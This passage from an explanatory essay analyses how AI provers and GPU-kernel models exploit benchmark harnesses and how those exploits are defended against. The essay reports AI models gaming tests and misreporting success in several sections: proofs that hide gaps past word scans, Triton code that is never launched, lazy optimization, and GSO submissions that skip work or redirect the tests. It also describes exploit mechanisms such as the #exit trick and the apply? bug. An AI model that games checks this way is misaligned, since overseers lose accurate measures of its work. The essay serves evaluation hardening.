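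His confidence comes from how much reviewers can inspect. The exported proof contains no executable code, so they can safely load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways. For example, when someone writes the faulty declaration behind the false Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean also tends to need distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for. Max himself observed that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, found the cheat. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit inside a huge proof, since language models can produce 100 million lines of code.

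These defences work mainly against exploits of Lean. A theorem with a subtly wrong statement needs no suspicious commands. Its declarations can be written out as source code and read back without an error, and every kernel will accept it. Thomas admits that his analysis barely covers this kind of failure. Anyone estimating the odds would therefore have to consider exploits and wrong statements separately, even though either one settles the bet.

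The two men also agree that a win for Max would show a "dire need" to harden Lean. That follows if the flaw is a soundness bug. But if the flaw is a wrong statement, a perfect kernel would accept the same proof, and the effort would be better spent reviewing statements.

Thomas sorts exploits by how much metaprogramming they use, how widely they are spread through the code, and how close they are to the core task of checking mathematics. These scales are meant to show where reviewers might miss an exploit, and unlike the three layers, they give little indication of who should repair it. He also wishes that Lean had a written mathematical specification of its type theory, instead of one defined implicitly by what the kernel accepts. Without a written specification, it can be hard to distinguish a fault in Lean's logic from a bug in its kernel, although the developers list them as separate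 assumptions.

Max and Thomas propose that people treat formal definitions with the suspicion that mathematicians give to new axioms. A small example shows the danger. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and nobody knows whether an odd one exists. The following Lean code appears to settle the question:

```lean
def Perfect (n : Nat) : Prop := n = 6
theorem perfect_even (n : Nat) (h : Perfect n) : n % 2 = 0 := by
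  unfold Perfect at h
  omega
```

The proof is valid, but the definition means only that n is 6. `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual, because the file adds no axiom. A false definition like this is easy to spot in two lines but much harder among the hundreds of definitions a research theorem may rely on.

Definitions and axioms carry different risks. A contradictory axiom makes every statement provable, including those unrelated to its subject. An ordinary definition only names an expression that Lean could already state, so a bad one cannot make an unrelated false theorem provable. A bad definition does harm when the theorem's statement depends on it, directly or through other definitions. A definition that appears only inside the proof does not change what the theorem claims.

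Reviewers can therefore apply the proposal to a limited set of definitions. Lean can trace which definitions a statement depends on, and `comparator` already does so when it compares a submission with the trusted file. If the trusted file contained the definition of `Perfect` above, the comparison would still succeed. Max and Thomas want widely used tools for managing the trust that large formalizations require, whether people or AI systems wrote them.

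## Which defences each view recommends

If exploits fall into separate layers, each layer needs its own defence, but if they all come from one list of trusted parts, it makes more sense to look for defences that work wherever the fault is. People who run benchmarks and train models have tried both kinds of defence, and several have published results.

### Faults that only a review of the problems can fix

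Repairing one layer often doesn't help another. Ammanamanchi and colleagues argue that reviewing problem statements cannot fix a kernel bug, and that restricting tactics cannot restore a missing hypothesis.

The researchers also measured how often problem statements need attention. They wrote programs that check for common mistakes and ran them on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The versions contain 10,318 problems in total, but many problems appear in several versions.

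One program looks for subtraction of natural numbers. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. When the program finds a − b, it tries to prove from the problem's assumptions that b is no larger than a. If it can't, it reports the subtraction.

FormalMath, the largest of the five benchmarks, contains a problem where this matters. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. In Lean, however, b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so all three values give 5, and N contains neither 1 nor 2. The Lean statement that M is a subset of N is therefore false, because 2 is in M.

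The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, for example that a formula might divide by zero, and many may be harmless. The researchers describe 398 findings as certified, meaning a machine-checkable argument shows that the problem is unprovable or trivially true. Half of these are the 199 ProverBench axioms, which may not meet that description. Every version of the other four benchmarks had fewer than three certified findings per 100 problems, so these faults alone could change a score by at most three percentage points.

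To see how corrections affect scores, the researchers corrected 20 problems with certified faults by hand and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original problems, which were unprovable as stated. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. A prover could solve the uncorrected problems only by cheating, so they could serve as the canaries that GasStationManager proposed. But 20 problems are too few to estimate how much faulty statements lower scores in general.

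Faulty statements can also raise scores. Provers had lower pass rates on a corrected version of ProofNet because some of the original statements were weaker than the textbook exercises and easier to prove. A better kernel would not have changed any of these results.

The checking programs can't determine whether a Lean statement matches the English problem, so the researchers asked language models to do it. They used 92 problems and asked about six kinds of error in each. Depending on the model and its settings, the models found 80% to 91% of the errors, but only 20% to 30% of the errors they reported were real. The researchers chose these problems because they had known errors. Errors are probably rarer in an ordinary benchmark, so an even larger share of the reported errors would be false. The researchers recommend using the models as a first screen and having people make the final decision.

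The models also found some errors more easily than others, so one method does not suit every fault, even within the specification. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, scored 0.51 for missing or incorrect conditions and 0.18 for mistranslations, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct.

Some of the researchers' advice uses a change in one layer to prevent an error in another. If an author mistypes a variable's name, Lean's `autoImplicit` feature can treat the mistyped name as a new variable, and the file still compiles. The researchers advise switching the feature off, so a change in Lean's settings prevents an error in the specification. Provers can also expose errors in a specification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than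 the question Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

### One flaw in several classes

Computer security researchers ran into the problem of ambiguous labels decades ago. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, held that a classification of security flaws should put each flaw in exactly one class, as biologists do with species. One benefit would be that the number of flaws in each class suggests where to concentrate effort. They showed that each of two flaws fits several classes under each of three existing schemes, depending on the level of abstraction used to describe it.

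The `apply?` bug has the same ambiguity. It is both an error in how Lean's elaborator handles messages and a flaw in the benchmark's harness, which treats the absence of errors as success.

Ambiguity also affects the counts in the 2026 audit. The 199 axioms are in ProverBench's own problem files, which suggests a fault in the specification. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues list improper axioms among the evaluation loopholes. Evaluation faults make up half of the certified findings or none of them, depending on which label a reader uses, so dividing a budget according to these totals could give very different results.

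This criticism matters less for choosing a repair. Deleting an axiom from the problem file and rejecting proofs that use it both work, so either label will lead a developer to a useful repair.

In a later paper, *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, Bishop proposed breaking each flaw into small "primitive conditions" that must hold for the flaw to exist. He hypothesized that preventing those conditions would also prevent undiscovered flaws.

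We can try this on two exploits from earlier sections. The `#exit` trick needs three conditions:

1. The submission can make Lean stop reading the file.
2. The harness treats the absence of errors as success.
3. The harness looks for the theorem in the text of the file and not among the theorems that Lean accepted.

The `apply?` bug replaces the first condition with a suppressed error message but still needs the other two. Banning `#exit` or patching Lean's error messages would each stop only one of the two exploits. A harness that requires the named theorem to be among those Lean accepted removes the third condition, which stops both exploits and any future one that works by keeping the theorem from reaching the kernel. The IronFleet build tool that approved programs after the prover had crashed had a weakness much like the second condition, but in a different verification system.

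### Banned words and permitted axioms

The simplest defence against cheating in Lean is a list of banned words, such as `sorry` and `native_decide`. Whoever writes the list has to anticipate every way to cheat. A list of permitted axioms is easier to get right, because it only requires knowing which axioms an honest proof uses.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) measured the difference on PutnamBench's 659 problems. They tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B both writing whole proofs independently and using a tree search that proposed intermediate steps and spent more attempts on the promising ones. They first accepted proofs that compiled and did not contain the word `sorry`. They then added `#print axioms` to each accepted proof and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that marks a gap.

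| Method and attempts per problem | Solved according to the word scan | Solved after the axiom check |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 attempts | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs, 128 attempts | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 attempts | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 attempts | 44 | 25 |

The word scan also distorted the comparison between the two methods. At 32 attempts, tree search appeared to solve 14 more problems than whole-proof sampling, but the real difference was 7. The same check found no hidden gaps in successful proofs from two other provers, or from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on three other benchmarks. A team that tested its word scan only on those proofs would have found nothing wrong with it.

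The removed proofs followed the pattern of the `apply?` bug, but in these runs Lean kept the theorem and recorded the gap as an axiom. In the cases Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe, Lean dropped the theorem. `#print axioms` would then report an unknown name, and the harness would have to count that as a failure. If the command runs inside the submitted file, code higher up in the file can also change how Lean reads it. `comparator` avoids this by reading the axioms from an exported copy of the proof.

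*FormalQualBench* is a Lean benchmark of theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams in mathematics. Its developers tell users to check every proof with `comparator`, and their sample configuration permits only Lean's three standard axioms.

Stricter checking does not always address the actual error. In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, Hatfield (2026) presented a test of Gemini 3 Flash on 297 conjectures from Google DeepMind's collection of open problems. The harness both banned 19 words and checked the axioms. One proof passed, apparently solving Problem 24 on the mathematician Ben Green's list. Another Lean user recommended `comparator`, and Hatfield acknowledged that the existing checks would not catch a submission that redefined part of the statement.

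However, the proof had no such fault. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the model had proved a trivial upper bound already in the literature, which the collection had wrongly labelled as open research. `comparator` would presumably have accepted the proof too. Hatfield agreed to withdraw the claim and remove the problem.

The same limit applies to Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, which accepts any solution that is correct and passes `comparator`. Its organisers used AI tools, including the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, to help prepare many of the problems. Since the proofs are strictly checked, errors are now more likely to come from the problem statements. The organisers prefer problems with a published informal solution, which reviewers can compare with the formal statement.

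### Hack checks during training

GPU benchmarks can require a word instead of banning one. AutoTriton, an AI system that writes GPU programs in the Python-like language Triton, received no reward in training for code without the marker `@triton.jit`. A model could satisfy this rule by writing a Triton program and never calling it. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that about 10% of the released model's answers to KernelBench's single-operation problems were still hacks.

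Liu and colleagues instead recorded which Triton programs the GPU launched during the test. They ran each submission in both PyTorch's training mode, which is the default, and its evaluation mode, because one cheating program had skipped the real calculation in training mode. A submission that launched no Triton program in either mode counted as incorrect.

While the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with this check, the share of hacks on problems that combine several operations fell from about 20% to about 3%. On single-operation problems, the trained model's share was 1.7%. In a comparison using a smaller model, training without the check stopped helping after about 50 steps, while training with it kept raising the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. The check therefore improved the models at the intended task and made the scores more accurate.

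These percentages include only the hacks that the check can detect. A Triton program that fills a softmax output with zeros launches on the GPU, so it would pass the check. It would also pass the numerical test if the tolerance were loose.

The check also did not stop what the researchers call lazy optimization. One model wrote a Triton program for a minor summation and left everything else to PyTorch. Its program accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time, compared with 86.15% in a better solution to which the researchers compared it. The lazy solution was correct and it did use Triton, so the harness had no reason to reject it. The researchers changed the reward instead:

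R = C · (1 + min(s, 3) + p)

Here C is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, s is the speedup, and p is the share of GPU time spent in the model's own programs. The researchers also discarded most training samples with a low p. Together these changes substantially increased the share of programs that were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. The hack check repaired the harness, and the new reward changed what counted as success. They needed both, which supports treating the layers separately.

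The limit of 3 on the speedup helps against faults in any layer. Wafer's faulty softmax, with its apparent speedup of 104.89x, would earn no more for speed than a correct program three times as fast as the original. But it would still earn the maximum for speed, so the limit reduces the incentive for extreme speedups without stopping the exploit.

### Graders that read the code

GSO, a benchmark in which AI models speed up real software projects, uses GPT-5 to look for cheating after the tests have run. GPT-5 receives the tests, an expert's solution, the submitted solution and written criteria. The benchmark uses the majority verdict from several independent judgements.

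By this measure, 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests, and the rate was as high as 30% for some models. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were hacks that also reached 95% of the expert's speedup, which the main score requires. Even so, adjusting for them moved OpenAI's o3 from second to sixth place on the leaderboard.

One submission had to determine whether a list of row numbers was consecutive. It checked only the first, middle and last numbers, so it treated 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 as consecutive and returned rows 0 to 4. Another made a program faster by deleting a feature the tests did not cover. A third made the tests run a different copy of the library from the one the model was supposed to improve.

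Each of these has a narrower remedy. An extra test input would catch the first, a test of the missing feature would catch the second, and a better isolated harness would stop the third. But the developers would have to know about each trick beforehand, whereas someone who reads the code can notice all three. Reading the code helps most when the specification is incomplete, as it usually is for real software. A complete formal proof needs less such judgement, because an odd-looking proof is still valid if the kernel is right to accept it.

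Nobody can be sure how often such a grader is wrong. GSO's developers refined their criteria by examining hundreds of the hacks the grader had flagged, which reveals false alarms but not the hacks it missed. They acknowledge that what counts as a hack can be surprisingly unclear, and they expect better models to cheat in subtler ways. Such graders can also reject honest work, as two models did in GasStationManager's small test.

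Several exploits came to light without a special check, because someone doubted a surprising result. Wafer's engineers investigated an implausible speedup, and the *LongCat-Flash-Prover* team a sudden rise in successful proofs. Hatfield had also wondered how a small model could have solved one of Green's problems. Investigating surprises takes little effort and doesn't require knowing which layer is at fault, but it misses exploits with believable results, such as the four false solutions among DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's first 13.

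### Defences for the ambiguous cases

The table compares the repair that a layer label implies with a defence that worked or would work. The second column gives the results of the location, role and repair tests, in that order.

| Case | Location; role; repair | Repair that the label implies | Defence that worked or would work | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False string result proved with `native_decide` | Lean's compiled code; decides; Lean's developers | Checker: correct the function | Permit only the three standard axioms | Kernel bugs, and rejection of honest proofs that need compiled code |
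| `apply?` bug | Lean's error handling; carries the verdict; Lean's developers or the harness's | Harness: use a version of Lean that reports the error | Require the named theorem and check its axioms | A theorem with the right name but a changed meaning |
| Malformed number | Disputed; decides; SafeVerify's developer | Checker: strengthen the kernel's arithmetic | Rebuild the proof from exported text, as `comparator` does | Kernel bugs that survive the export, such as the Collatz bug |
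| Altered plus sign | The harness's text comparison; sets what counts; the people who run the harness | Specification: review the problem statement | Compare the elaborated statements | An error in the trusted statement |
| Zeros accepted as a softmax | Test code; sets what counts; any of the three layers | Harness: tighten the constant | Measure the error relative to the whole output | Errors in a small part of the output, and unannounced loss of precision |
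| `True` in the statement of B3 | Theorem statement; sets what counts and discloses the answer; the authors or whoever reports the score | Specification: replace the answer with a blank | Report that the prover had the answer | Unfair comparison with provers that found their own answers |
| Blank filled with the question | The blank; no component judges the answer; the people who run the benchmark | Specification: rewrite the theorem | Permit only listed constants in the answer | Restatements that use only those constants, and rejection of unusual honest answers |
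| Axiom in a problem file | Problem file or harness; supplies an assumption; the authors or the harness's developers | Specification: delete the axiom | Reject all but the three standard axioms | Rejection of honest proofs that need the benchmark's own axioms |
| Revised mathlib definition | Mathlib; sets what counts; the people who maintain the build configuration | Specification: rewrite the problem | Pin the benchmark to one version of mathlib | Bugs in the old version of Lean |
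| Known bound labelled as an open problem | The collection's label; none of the three roles; the collection's maintainers | None | A mathematician compares the statement with the literature | Other wrong labels |

People waste effort when a label leads them to look for a fault in the wrong part. The test of role assigns the altered plus sign to the specification, but a reviewer could reread the benchmark's statement many times without finding an error. If the malformed number is called a checker fault, people will look at the kernel's arithmetic, although an attacker could build other malformed objects that have nothing to do with numbers. If the softmax case is called a harness fault, the natural fix is a smaller constant, which would also reject some legitimate programs that add up long lists of numbers.

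A label can also make people wait for someone else to fix the fault. Only Lean's developers can correct the string function, but a benchmark that permitted only the three standard axioms was already safe before anyone discovered the fault. In several other rows, the fault also lies outside the harness, but the harness can defend against it effectively. The people who run a benchmark control their own harness but may have to ask others to change Lean, mathlib or a published dataset.

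Labels help most when a fault concerns what the problem means. If developers know that a hypothesis is missing, they can rule out a second kernel, a sandbox or a longer list of banned words, because someone who understands the mathematics has to read the statement. Labels also help developers decide how to test a repair. They can run known exploits against a changed harness, but they have to compare a corrected problem statement with the original problem again.

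The layers are also useful when two good pieces of advice conflict. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend pinning a benchmark to specific versions of Lean and mathlib, and also using patched versions of Lean. But a benchmark pinned to an old version keeps that version's bugs. The sample setup for *FormalQualBench* installs the `comparator` release for Lean 4.28 and leaves the second kernel switched off, so anyone who follows it is exposed to the Collatz bug, which Lean's developers fixed in version 4.32.2.

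Developers can treat pinning and patching separately, because pinning protects the meaning of the problem and patching protects the check of the proof. They could build the proof with the old version, export it, and check the export with an up-to-date kernel, if that kernel can read the older format.
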